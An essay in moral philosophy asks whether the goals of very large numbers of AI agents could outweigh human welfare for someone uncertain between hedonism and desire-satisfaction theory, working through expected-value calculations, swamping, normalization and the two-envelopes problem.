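# Could vast numbers of AI goals outweigh human welfare? Desire-satisfaction theories under moral uncertainty

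## Theories of welfare, uncertainty between them, and the problem of a common scale

Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. It is narrower than value in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting in the way that pleasure or friendship may be good for a person. A theory of welfare is a view about what makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it.

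Most writing on welfare concerns humans and other animals, but some philosophers have recently asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could have welfare too. The question matters partly because software is easy to copy, so there may one day be far more AI systems pursuing goals than there are humans. If those systems have wants in the sense that matters for welfare, their total welfare might exceed humanity's. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, though, so anyone who has to act needs a way to choose while unsure which theory is true.

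### Hedonism and desire-satisfaction theory

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. In the simplest version, that of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Unpleasant experiences include nausea and itching as well as pain.

According to desire-satisfaction theory, or desire theory for short, a life goes better when its subject gets what she wants and worse when she does not. Chris Heathwood (2014) sets out the standard details in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. The stronger the desire, the more its fulfilment benefits the person. Fulfilment requires only that the thing she wants happens; she need not feel satisfied. To value a whole life, some desire theorists add up the fulfilments and subtract the frustrations, while others ask which whole life the person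 most wants to lead.

The two theories often lead to the same answer for different reasons. If a woman takes a tablet because she wants her migraine to stop, and it does, her life has gone better on both theories. On hedonism this is because an unpleasant experience ended, and on the desire theory it is because she got what she wanted.

Hedonism and the desire theory disagree about a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. An "experience machine" can give a person whatever experiences she would most value for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she is on it. Suppose she most wants to write a great novel. The machine gives her every experience of writing one, including the delight of finishing it. According to hedonism, she is better off plugging in if her experiences there would be more pleasant than those outside. On the desire theory,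 much of what she wants never happens, because she wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Some people might refuse the machine out of duty to others, so the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) has the reader imagine being the last person alive. According to the institute, most people still dislike the prospect, mainly because they want to do things in the actual world.

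The experience machine is a problem for hedonism, but the desire theory has an awkward case too, which Heathwood retells from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing about it. The simplest desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which Parfit thought implausible. Some desire theorists accept this result. Others, including Heathwood, have suggested counting a fulfilled desire only if the person is aware that it has been fulfilled.

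Neither case has ended the dispute. Hedonists can reply that people who value writing or reading for its own sake get more pleasure from it than people who chase pleasure directly, so hedonism can explain why the experience machine repels us. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being warns against dismissing hedonism after only briefly considering that thought experiment. A third family, objective list theories, holds that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Two theories are enough to show the difficulty that follows, and adding a third would lengthen the calculations without removing it.

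### An AI system that pursues goals and feels nothing

Hedonism and the desire theory usually agree about what benefits a person, because people mostly want pleasant things and mostly enjoy getting what they want. The two theories can disagree completely about what benefits an AI system.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss what they call language agents. Each combines a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, with software that stores the agent's observations and goals as written sentences and feeds them back to the model when the agent needs a plan. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their replies into its plans.

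A goal here is a state of an AI system that directs its behaviour toward an outcome. It may or may not also be a desire of the kind that matters for welfare. Suppose the Smallville agent feels nothing. On hedonism, whether its party succeeds or fails makes no difference to its welfare, because it has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. On a common account of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to meet that condition. If it does, then on a desire theory the party's success is good for it.

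Only some desire theories have this consequence. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense, which is a disposition to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction bears on welfare. A desire theorist who agrees with him can doubt that the agent qualifies. Other philosophers hold that nothing can have welfare without being conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject that requirement, and they also point out that some philosophers analyse pleasure as a kind of attitude, which an agent might have even if it lacks sensations. So hedonism and the desire theory do not always disagree about whether the agent has welfare. They disagree sharply when hedonism concerns felt experience and the desire theory counts behavioural goals, since hedonism then implies that the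 agent has no welfare and the desire theory implies that it has some.

The disagreement between hedonism and desire theories becomes sharper as the number of agents increases. On hedonism, a million agents that feel nothing have no welfare, the same as one. On a desire theory that counts their goals and lets welfare add up across individuals, a million equally successful agents have a million times as much welfare as one.

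### Credence and expected value across theories

A careful reader of these arguments may well end up unsure. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that she should be, because ethics is hard, informed people disagree about it, and people tend to be overconfident. They cite psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

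A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim or theory being true. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in hedonism and 0.3 in the desire theory thinks hedonism is more likely but is not certain of it. When the two theories recommend different things, she could follow the one she thinks more likely. Greaves and Ord object in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this approach can go badly wrong when credence is divided among many theories. Someone whose most likely theory has a credence of only 10 per cent might choose an option that she is 90 per cent sure is much worse than the alternative.

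They and MacAskill and colleagues favour treating uncertainty about theories the way a sensible gambler treats uncertainty about facts. The expected value across theories of an option is the sum, over theories, of the credence in each theory times the value of the option on that theory. (The literature also calls it expected choiceworthiness or expected moral value.) Suppose that a publisher accepts the novel on which Maria has worked for ten years. Say that this is worth 10 units to her on hedonism, for the pleasure it brings, and 20 on the desire theory, because she wanted it very badly. For the person with the credences above:

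Expected value = (credence in hedonism × value on hedonism) + (credence in desire theory × value on desire theory)

= (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 20) = 13

The method gives more weight to theories that are more likely and to theories on which more is at stake. Giving weight to the stakes explains most of the method's appeal, but it also causes most of its problems.

### Why the sum needs a common scale

Nothing in either theory makes the 10 and the 20 amounts of the same thing, although they look like it. Under the desire theory alone, a good review in a small magazine might be exactly halfway in value for Maria between publication and nothing. This usually means, as MacAskill and colleagues report, that a certainty of the review is exactly as good as an even chance of publication or nothing. Tests of this kind determine only the ratios between differences in value. They give the same results whether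 publication, review and nothing have the values 20, 10 and 0 or 20 million, 10 million and 0, so multiplying all of a theory's values by a million contradicts nothing in the theory.

Neither hedonism nor the desire theory contains a formula for converting its units of welfare into the other's. Celsius can be converted into Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, but the two theories disagree about what there is to measure.

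Rescaling changes only the size of the final sum when there is one benefit to evaluate, but it can change which option wins when the theories rank two options in opposite orders. Greaves and Ord show this with a small population example that compares the Total View, which values a population by the sum of everyone's welfare, with the Average View, which values it by the average.

| Population | Number of people | Average welfare | Total welfare |
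|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

On the Average View A is better, and on the Total View B is better. Give each view a credence of one half and enter the numbers as they stand. The expected value of B minus that of A is then

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = −12.5 + 100 = 87.5

so B comes out ahead. Now multiply every value on the Average View by a million. A still beats B on that view, and every ratio on it is as before. But the sum becomes

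½ × (25,000,000 − 50,000,000) + ½ × (400 − 200) = −12,500,000 + 100 = −12,499,900

and A comes out far ahead. The populations and the credences are the same in both sums. Only the unit has changed, and the unit was arbitrary to begin with.

To use expected value across theories, then, a person needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how much a unit of value on one theory is worth in units of another. Several philosophers, among them John Broome, have doubted that such claims are ever true, or true in more than a few cases. Greaves and Ord concede that if nothing constrains the scale, the method is doomed. MacAskill and colleagues think the doubt goes too far, and their counterexamples are fairly persuasive. For example, two moral theories might agree about everything involving human welfare and differ only in that one also counts animals. It would be strange to deny that saving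 a human life matters equally on both. Such cases show that some comparisons make sense. But theories that disagree about the nature of welfare itself have less in common, so the cases leave open whether hedonism and the desire theory are comparable.

Normalization is any rule that puts the values assigned by rival theories on one scale. Most proposals fall into two families. Normalization by shared content takes something the theories have in common and gives it the same value on each theory. Human anchoring, for example, does this with one benefit to a human being. Normalization by structure equalizes some feature of the pattern of values, whatever the options are, such as the gap between the best and worst options (range normalization) or the spread of values over all the options (variance normalization).

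### Outweighing within a theory, and swamping across theories

The sentence "AI goals matter more than human welfare" can mean two different things. Suppose first that a person is certain of the desire theory, in a version that counts AI goals as desires. She needs no intertheoretic comparison. She does have to settle how strong an AI goal is compared with a human desire, which may be very hard, but that is a question within her theory. If the AI total is larger, AI goals outweigh human welfare within the theory. Someone who rejects the theory can agree that it has this implication, much as a believer in the Average View can agree that population B has the larger total.

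Swamping is harder to dismiss. It happens when a theory held at low credence decides the overall ranking because far more is at stake on that theory than on its rivals. MacAskill and colleagues take an example from Brian Hedden that again compares the Average View with the Total View. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If everyone starts at one unit, the average falls by half a unit while the total rises by 6 billion units. If we assume, as seems natural, that a unit of average happiness is worth the same as a unit of total happiness, a person who maximizes expected value must favour the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident in the Average View. Hedden thinks this is crazy. Greaves and Ord, who call swamping "overpowering", find that it arises systematically as populations grow.

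A small credence in a moral theory might properly govern a choice if the theory implies that enough is at stake, just as a small chance of a large loss can properly govern an everyday choice. Greaves and Ord point out that a cyclist locks her bike although she thinks theft unlikely on any given day, because locking it takes little effort and losing it would be a large loss.

Suppose a person thinks the desire theory is probably false but isn't certain, and she must choose between benefiting humanity and satisfying the goals of a very large number of AI agents. Depending on how she normalizes the theories to a common scale, the number of agents may decide the choice in their favor, against the theories she finds most likely. If it does, she has to work out whether the fault lies with the normalization, with the desire theory for counting those goals, or with neither, in which case she should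 act on the result.

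## The argument that AI goals swamp human welfare

The argument that AI goals can decide such a choice, even for a person who doubts the desire theory, has five premises.

1. She has some credence in a desire theory of welfare, however small.
2. There is some probability that, if the desire theory is true, the goals of AI agents are desires of the kind that matter for welfare.
3. Welfare adds up across agents.
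4. The exchange rate between units of the desire theory and units of its rivals stays the same however many agents there are.
5. She should choose the option with the highest expected value across theories.

Together they imply that, above some number of agents, she should satisfy the agents' goals rather than benefit humanity.

The premise about credence is hard to reject. Citing Gwen Bradford, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that most philosophers of welfare reject experientialism, the view that only what affects a subject's conscious experience can affect her welfare. Hedonism about felt pleasure is a version of experientialism, so a hedonist who knows of this disagreement has reason to allow that she may be wrong.

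The probability that AI goals count is the probability she would give to the claim that these goals are welfare-relevant desires if she were certain that the desire theory was true. Someone who accepts Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction would set it low. But writers on the moral standing of AI systems often argue from small probabilities. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers estimates that multiply out to roughly a 2 per cent chance that near-future AI systems will have welfare and moral standing by way of sentience. It argues that a risk of that size is not negligible, while allowing that people could debate whether to ignore a chance of one in a hundred million. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar point about whole-brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. It argues that even if there is only a 1 per cent probability that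 emulations have moral interests, the expected harm of mistreating them is enormous. It concludes that such treatment needs a justification, a much weaker claim than that the emulations' interests outweigh everyone else's.

Adding welfare across agents matters because a single life can plausibly contain only so much of it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites Parfit's remark that it is difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as that of the best-off humans. A large enough population could reach the same total, and there is no conceptual limit on population size. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) defends the assumption behind this addition, that the importance of one person's well-being does not depend on whether other people exist or how well off they are. If Baker is right, and if the same holds for AI agents,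 satisfying the trillionth agent adds as much to the total as satisfying the first.

Because the exchange rate between the two theories is fixed, the agents' total grows with their number even when measured in units of hedonism. If a unit on the desire theory lost half its worth every time the number of agents doubled, that total would never grow.

Choice by expected value is the most disputed of the five premises. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins lists swamping among the problems of existing methods and attributes it to how they assign values to options. Greaves and Ord favour choice by expected value, but they use it to work out which outcome is better overall and leave open whether one ought always to bring about the better outcome. Someone who believes she owes more to her fellow humans could agree that satisfying the agents' goals would be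 better in expectation and still decline to do it. To keep that complication out of the calculations, the person choosing is assumed from here on to care only about total welfare.

### The standard case

Suppose she has the resources for only one of two projects. Option A gives each of 8 billion humans a benefit worth 1 unit on hedonism and 1 unit on the desire theory. Option B satisfies the goals of M AI agents and gives humans nothing. Each agent has 10 goals, and satisfying a goal is worth 0.01 unit on the desire theory, so each agent gets 0.1 unit on that theory, a tenth of what option A gives each human.

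The agents feel nothing, so on hedonism option B is worth zero. The agents exist whichever option she chooses, and 0.01 is the full difference in value between satisfying a goal and leaving it unsatisfied. Her credence is 0.9 in hedonism and 0.1 in the desire theory. For now, assume she is sure the goals count if the desire theory is true.

| Option | Value on hedonism (credence 0.9) | Value on the desire theory (credence 0.1) | Expected value |
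|---|---|---|---|
| A: benefit 8 billion humans | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| B: satisfy the goals of M agents | 0 | 0.1 × M | 0.01 × M |

The entries for humans are equal because of human anchoring. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* defends this kind of rule for comparing humans with other animals and with artificial systems.

Option B has the higher expected value when 0.01 × M exceeds 8 billion, which means M must exceed 800 billion. With a trillion agents, B has an expected value of 10 billion and A has 8 billion. She should then choose B, although she is 90 per cent confident that it does no good to anyone.

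Someone certain of the desire theory would switch to option B with far fewer agents. On that theory, B is better once 0.1 × M exceeds 8 billion, which happens when there are more than 80 billion agents. Between 80 billion and 800 billion, the agents outweigh humanity on the desire theory but do not swamp it in expectation. With 400 billion agents, for example, B is worth five times as much as A on the desire theory but half as much in expectation.

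Shulman and Bostrom explain how AI systems could outweigh humans under a theory of this kind. They point out that software is easy to copy and that many digital minds will probably need less income than a human does. Designers could also give such minds preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. A commenter in the forum discussion *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* raises a related possibility as an objection. The commenter imagines a short program that one could interpret as an agent that wants to print as many prime numbers as it can, and asks what prevents the conclusion that we should tile the universe with such agents to maximize desire satisfaction. Even being 90 per cent sure that the desire theory is false does not easily avoid that conclusion,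 because in the standard case it only raises the threshold from 80 billion agents to 800 billion.

With 800 billion agents, B is better than A by 72 billion units on the desire theory and worse by 8 billion units on hedonism. This 9-to-1 ratio exactly offsets her 9-to-1 odds in favour of hedonism.

### Why every credence above zero has a threshold

The same reasoning works with any numbers. Write H for the human stake, which is the total value of the benefit to humans. Write c for the credence in the desire theory, q for the probability that the agents' goals count if that theory is true, and u for the units of welfare that each agent gets if they do. Option A is worth H on both theories, so its expected value is H. Option B has some value only if the desire theory is true and the goals count, so it is better in expectation when

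c × q × u × M > H

In the standard case c is 0.1, q is 1, u is 0.1 and H is 8 billion.

If c, q and u are all above zero, option B has the higher expected value whenever M is large enough. The product c × q × u is positive, however small, and stays the same as M grows. Dividing H by this product gives a threshold, M\*, which is finite because H is finite. B's lead over A in expected value is c × q × u × (M − M\*), which is positive for every M above M\* and grows without limit. A smaller positive credence raises M\* but leaves it finite.

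| Credence in the desire theory | Agents needed for B to win | Ratio of stakes at that point (desire theory to hedonism) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 billion | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 800 billion | 9 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 8 trillion | 99 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 80 trillion | 999 to 1 |
| 0.000001 | 80 quadrillion | 999,999 to 1 |

Each tenfold cut in credence multiplies the threshold by ten, but a population grows tenfold in fewer than four doublings. Lowering the credence from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore offsets fewer than seven doublings. This gives limited protection when the agents are software. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until other constraints stop it.

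Doubt about whether the goals count raises the threshold in the same way. Suppose she keeps her credence of 0.1 in the desire theory but thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that, on that theory, the agents' goals count. (*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* gives the same estimate, but for sentience rather than goals.) The product of c and q is then 0.002, and the threshold rises from 800 billion agents to 40 trillion.

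Nor does the proof depend on the human benefit having the same value on both theories. Let one unit on the desire theory be worth k units on hedonism. In the standard case option A is then worth (0.9 + 0.1 × k) × 8 billion, option B is worth 0.01 × k × M, and B wins when

M > 8 billion × (10 + 90 ÷ k)

If k is 1, the threshold is 800 billion agents, as before. If a unit on the desire theory is worth a hundredth of a unit on hedonism, the threshold is about 72 trillion. If it is worth a hundred units, the threshold is about 87 billion. No value of k brings it down to 80 billion, because with fewer agents than that, option A is better on both theories. The exchange rate can therefore make a large practical difference, but as long as it is fixed and above zero, B wins once there are enough agents.

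She may also be unsure how many agents there will be. Because B's expected value is proportional to M, she can use the expected number of agents in place of M. A 1 per cent chance of 100 trillion agents, with none otherwise, gives an expected number of 1 trillion, which is above the threshold of 800 billion. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Even if 8 billion agents were certain to exist, they would be only a hundredth of the threshold number. But the paper also notes that an expected value would depend mostly on unlikely scenarios with very large numbers of certain kinds of minds.

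### The precedent in population ethics

Greaves and Ord established a result of this form for population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. They consider a person whose credence is spread over several rival views, including the Total View, the Average View and Thomas Hurka's variable value views, on which each additional person adds less value as the population grows. Two others are person-affecting views. Presentism holds that only past and present people matter, and necessitarianism holds that only people who will exist whatever one chooses matter. Greaves and Ord then compare pairs of options in three scenarios as the number of people grows.

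In the simplest scenario, the choice is whether to add one person whose life is worth living but whose welfare is below the average. On the Total View, adding them improves things by the amount of their welfare, regardless of how many people already exist. On the Average View, it makes things worse, but by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the existing population grows, because one person hardly changes the average of a large group. The same is true of the variable value views. On the person-affecting views, adding the person makes no difference.

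Suppose everyone in the existing population has a welfare of 50 and a new person would have a welfare of 25. Adding the new person raises total welfare by 25 whatever the size of the population, but lowers average welfare by 5 if there are already 4 people and by 0.25 if there are 99. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in the Average View and 0.01 in the Total View, who treats a unit of average welfare as worth a unit of total welfare, would assign a higher expected value to adding the person once the population reaches 99. If she treated a unit of average welfare as worth a million units of total welfare, the population would have to reach about 99 million.

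Greaves and Ord point out that this reverses the common intuition that adding someone with below-average welfare improves a small population and makes a large one worse. That intuition was a main reason for proposing variable value views. The reversal occurs because expected value under uncertainty matches the Total View when the population is large.

The extinction scenario compares two policies that Greaves and Ord label Safe and Risky. Risky makes the present generation slightly better off but adds a small chance that humanity dies out. On a person-affecting view, Risky is better by an amount that depends only on the gain to present people. On the Total View, the loss from extinction grows with the number of people who would otherwise have lived, so the gap between Safe and Risky grows without limit as that number increases. On every rival view that favours Risky, the gap stays below some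 ceiling however large the number becomes.

Their space settlement scenario has the same structure. People alive at the time accept a somewhat lower quality of life so that humanity can settle other planets. This is a loss of fixed size on the person-affecting views, but on the Total View the gain grows with the number of settlements, provided the settlers' lives are worth living.

The three scenarios lead to one limit result. Given any nonzero credence in the Total View and any fixed way of comparing the theories, the option that is better on the Total View has the higher expected value once the relevant population is large enough. Greaves and Ord add that the normalization must not vary with population size. They also show that every increase in the population improves that option's relative standing, so the ranking changes only once. Because the option's lead grows without limit, even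 one that only slightly raises the chance of settling space can have the higher expected value if the possible population is large enough.

A limit result does not show that any realistic population is large enough. To test this, Greaves and Ord calculate the stakes for a person whose credence is divided between the Total View and a person-affecting view. They assume that the two views assign the same value to a change in an existing person's welfare. In their extinction-risk example, humanity can expect to survive another million years, with 7 billion people per century each living for a hundred years, which gives 70 trillion future lives. The present generation can reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each member gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare.

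On the Total View, the reduction in risk is worth 700 million lifetimes and the sacrifice loses 7 million, so Safe is better by 693 million. On the person-affecting view, Risky is better by 7 million. The ratio of these differences is 99 to 1, so the person should choose Safe if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1 per cent of her credence in the person-affecting view.

Greaves and Ord imagine humanity settling 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in our galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average, has a tenth of Earth's population, and offers a quality of life half as good. Present people give up 10 per cent of their quality of life for a hundred years. These assumptions make the gain on the Total View 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence in the Total View of slightly more than 1 in 100 million is enough to favour settlement.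 Greaves and Ord call the numbers speculative but say that the conclusion holds under large changes to them, for example if there were only ten settlements and each lasted a thousand years. By the same arithmetic, the ratio would then be about 49 to 1, and a credence of more than about 2 per cent in the Total View would still be enough.

All these figures come from normalization by shared content. Greaves and Ord find that swamping is much harder to produce under structural rules such as variance normalization, though still possible on some versions.

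### From future people to AI agents

Greaves and Ord do not discuss AI, so applying their result to AI goals is an inference, though mathematically a fairly direct one. The desire theory replaces the Total View, hedonism replaces the person-affecting view, and the number of agents replaces the number of future people. On hedonism the gap between the two options stays at 8 billion units however large M becomes, while on the desire theory it grows without limit. With 8 trillion agents the ratio between the gaps is 99 to 1, the same as in the extinction example. Matching the ratio of 100 million to 1 from the settlement example would take about 8 quintillion agents.

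The inference is weaker where it relies on a common scale. The Total View and presentism, as Greaves and Ord describe them, disagree only about whose welfare counts, so an existing person's welfare is a natural common unit. Hedonism and the desire theory have no such unit, so the claim that one human benefit has the same value on both needs a separate defence. The proof above assumes that an exchange rate exists and stays fixed.

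The options in Greaves and Ord's scenarios also affect which people will ever exist, whereas in the standard case the same humans and agents exist under both options. Someone who thinks it is neutral to create new individuals therefore cannot use that view to dismiss option B, though they might if option B also created the agents.

### What escapes the result

A credence of exactly zero, either in the desire theory or in the claim that AI goals count on it, makes the expected value of option B zero for every M. This condition is demanding because a person who assigns zero to a claim, and updates her credences in the standard way, cannot be moved by any later argument or evidence for it. If she is instead 99.9 per cent sure that the claim is false, the threshold in the standard case rises to 80 trillion agents.

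The result also fails if the value of satisfying AI goals has an upper bound. Suppose that on the desire theory the agents' total benefit stays below 50 billion units, however many agents there are. With a credence of 0.1 in that theory, the expected value of B stays below 5 billion, so A has the higher expected value at every M. Any cap below 80 billion units would have the same effect.

Baker explains that a cap is less secure than it seems because the person choosing will usually have some credence in theories without one. In his example, the first option is worth 10 and the second is worth 5 on a moderate theory with credence 0.99999. On an extreme theory with credence 0.00001, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 1,000,000. The expected values are about 10 and 15, so the second option wins. If the extreme theory could assign no value above 100, the second option would be worth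 only about 5. But that helps only if every theory with positive credence has a bound, and Baker thinks that a person who is genuinely uncertain cannot rule out all the unbounded ones. In the standard case, suppose she has credence 0.099 in the capped desire theory and 0.001 in an uncapped version. The capped version adds at most 4.95 billion units to B. The uncapped version adds 0.0001 × M, which makes up the remaining 3.05 billion once there are 30.5 trillion agents.

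A scale that shifts with M also avoids the swamping conclusion, because it violates a condition of the limit result. Under range normalization, for example, each unit on the desire theory counts for less as the number of agents grows, because the gap between the options must stay the same size. If A and B are the only options, the choice then depends only on credence, and A wins by 0.9 to 0.1 for every M above 80 billion.

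A rival theory can also avoid being swamped if, on that theory, the case against option B grows without limit too. Greaves and Ord give the artificial example of a Reverse Total View, on which an outcome's value is minus its value on the Total View. Critical level views are a more serious example. On these views, adding a person improves an outcome only if her welfare is above a certain level, and otherwise makes it worse, even if her life is worth living. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several such views has the same effect as credence in a single view whose critical level is the weighted average of theirs. They concede that their conclusions could be reversed if the additional lives are mediocre, or if the person deciding has a lot of credence in a high critical level.

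That exception could matter for AI agents, because the benefit per agent in the standard case is so small. Suppose that option B creates the agents, each with a lifetime welfare of 0.1 unit, and that the person's credence in the desire theory is split equally between the Total View and a view with a critical level of 1 unit. The effective critical level is 0.5, so each new agent counts as a loss of 0.4 unit on the desire theory. Adding agents then makes option B worse without limit. This does not prevent swamping if the agents already exist, since critical levels apply only to adding lives.

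The stakes on hedonism could also grow with M if the same hardware could run minds that feel pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers might design digital minds to have longer and more intense pleasures than evolution gave humans. Suppose the hardware could run M such minds instead of the agents that feel nothing, and each would have pleasure worth 0.1 unit on hedonism. With her credence of 0.9 in hedonism, this third option has an expected value of at least 0.09 × M, nine times that of option B. The desire theory would no longer swamp hedonism, but humanity would do worse than before, because the third option overtakes option A when M is about 89 billion, while option B does so at 800 billion.

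## Fixing the scale by human welfare

The standard case assumes that the benefit option A gives each human is worth as much on the desire theory as on hedonism. If it were worth only a hundredth as much on the desire theory, the threshold for option B would rise from 800 billion agents to about 72 trillion.

Human anchoring starts with a human benefit that the theories agree on, then uses each theory's own ratios to value everything else. Such a benefit is easy to find for two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over animals. Hedonism and the desire theory define welfare differently, but both apply to humans, who often have pleasures and desires together, as the woman with the migraine did. An AI agent that has goals but no feelings offers no such overlap, because only the desire theory applies to it.

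The philosopher Andrew Sepielli once proposed that two theories agree, and so share a unit, wherever the ratios between their differences in value match. MacAskill and colleagues show that this rule contradicts itself, because it can give two different exchange rates between the same two theories. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years, and saving either would give her 9 more. On both theories, saving the second woman adds as much value as saving the first, so the ratios match. The utilitarian counts each rescue as 9 units. A prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length counts it as 1 unit, since √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If the women have instead already lived 64 years, the ratios still match, but the prioritarian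 counts each rescue as about 0.54 units, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

Sepielli gave up the proposal. Anyone who wants to fix the scale by agreement therefore has to pick a particular benefit and give a reason for picking it.

### Chickens, humans and two envelopes

The choice of benefit matters because of a puzzle about money. A person picks one of two sealed envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much as the other. She reasons that the envelope she didn't pick is equally likely to hold twice as much as hers or half as much, so on average it holds 1.25 times as much and she should swap. After swapping, she can use the same reasoning to justify swapping back.

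Her mistake is to use "the amount in my envelope" as a unit. If the envelopes hold £50 and £100, swapping doubles her money when she holds £50 and halves it when she holds £100. She is equally likely to gain or lose £50, so on average she gains nothing by swapping.

Holden Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, faced a version of this problem when considering how a foundation should divide its grants between humans and farm animals. He compares an animal-inclusive worldview, on which improving a chicken's life is worth at least 1 per cent as much as improving a human's, with a human-centric one, on which it is worth nothing.

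One method holds the value of an improved human life fixed across moral views. If an animal-inclusive view gives a chicken 1 per cent of a human's weight and a human-only view gives it none, someone with a credence of one half in each gives a chicken an expected weight of 0.5 × 1 per cent + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 per cent of a human's. Helping 300,000 chickens then counts as much as helping 300,000 × 0.005 = 1,500 humans, so a grant that does this beats one that helps 1,000 humans. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens does not, because it is equivalent to helping only 500 humans. Even a credence of 10 per cent in the animal-inclusive view gives each chicken 0.1 per cent of a human's weight, which would still send a great deal of money to chickens.

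The other method holds the value of an improved chicken life fixed. An improved human life is then worth at most 100 improved chicken lives on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number of them on the human-centric view. The astronomical number dominates the average, so, as Karnofsky observes, a credence of 10 per cent in the human-centric view has nearly the same effect as certainty. He finds it more intuitive to fix the value of an improved human life but sees no clear principle for choosing that method.

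The two methods conflict because averaging a ratio and then inverting it gives a different result from inverting it and then averaging. If a ratio is equally likely to be 2 or ½, its average is 1.25, and the inverse of that is 0.8. The inverted ratio is also equally likely to be ½ or 2, so its average is 1.25, not 0.8. For any positive quantity that might take more than one value, the average of the inverses is larger than the inverse of the average. Each method therefore favours whichever party it does not use as the unit.

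### The agent as the unit

In the standard case an agent has no welfare on hedonism. Suppose for the moment that it has a little, a millionth of what each human gets from option A. On the desire theory it still gets a tenth. With credences of 0.9 in hedonism and 0.1 in the desire theory, the two anchors give:

Human as the unit: one agent = (0.9 × 0.000001) + (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.01 humans

Agent as the unit: one human = (0.9 × 1,000,000) + (0.1 × 10) = 900,001 agents

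Now suppose there are a trillion agents. If the human is the unit, B is worth about 10 billion and A is worth 8 billion, so B ranks higher. If the agent is the unit, B is worth a trillion and A is worth 8 billion × 900,001, or about 7.2 quadrillion. A is then worth about 7,200 times as much as B, even though the theories' rankings and the credences are the same in both cases.

| Agent's value on hedonism, as a fraction of a human's | One human's expected worth in agents | Agents needed for B to win, agent as the unit | Agents needed for B to win, human as the unit |
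|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 901 | 7.2 trillion | 734 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 900,001 | 7.2 quadrillion | about 800 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 900,000,001 | 7.2 quintillion | about 800 billion |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | 800 billion |

When human welfare is the unit, it makes almost no difference whether an agent's welfare on hedonism is a millionth or a billionth of a human's, but that difference multiplies the threshold by a thousand if the agent's welfare is the unit. The choice between A and B then depends on the exact size of a nearly worthless benefit, which nobody could estimate.

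If the agent's benefit on hedonism is zero, we cannot anchor the scale on the agent. Doing so would mean rescaling hedonism until the agent's benefit on it equals its benefit on the desire theory, and no multiplier turns zero into a positive number. Michael St. Jules, who defends human anchoring in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, makes this point about chickens. Because there is some chance that chickens do not matter at all, a scale based on them gives humans an infinite or undefined expected weight, and he thinks such a scale is useless for guiding action.

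He considers two repairs. One is to treat the zero as an infinitesimal, but he finds this ad hoc, and it amounts to denying that chickens might not matter. The other is to average over the facts within each theory before comparing theories. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agents feel pleasure, worth a tenth of a human's benefit. An agent's expected welfare on hedonism is then 0.0001, a human is worth 9,001 agents across the two theories, and the threshold is 72 trillion. The sum is now well defined. But this method treats an agent's average value as equal on hedonism and on the desire theory, and hardly anyone who held either theory would find that a natural way to compare them.

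### The argument from our own case

The trouble at zero counts against using the agent as the anchor, but it does not show that the human is the right one. St. Jules also argues directly for the human anchor. The argument's central idea, which he credits to Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver, is to treat the problem as uncertainty about how other beings compare with what we experience directly.

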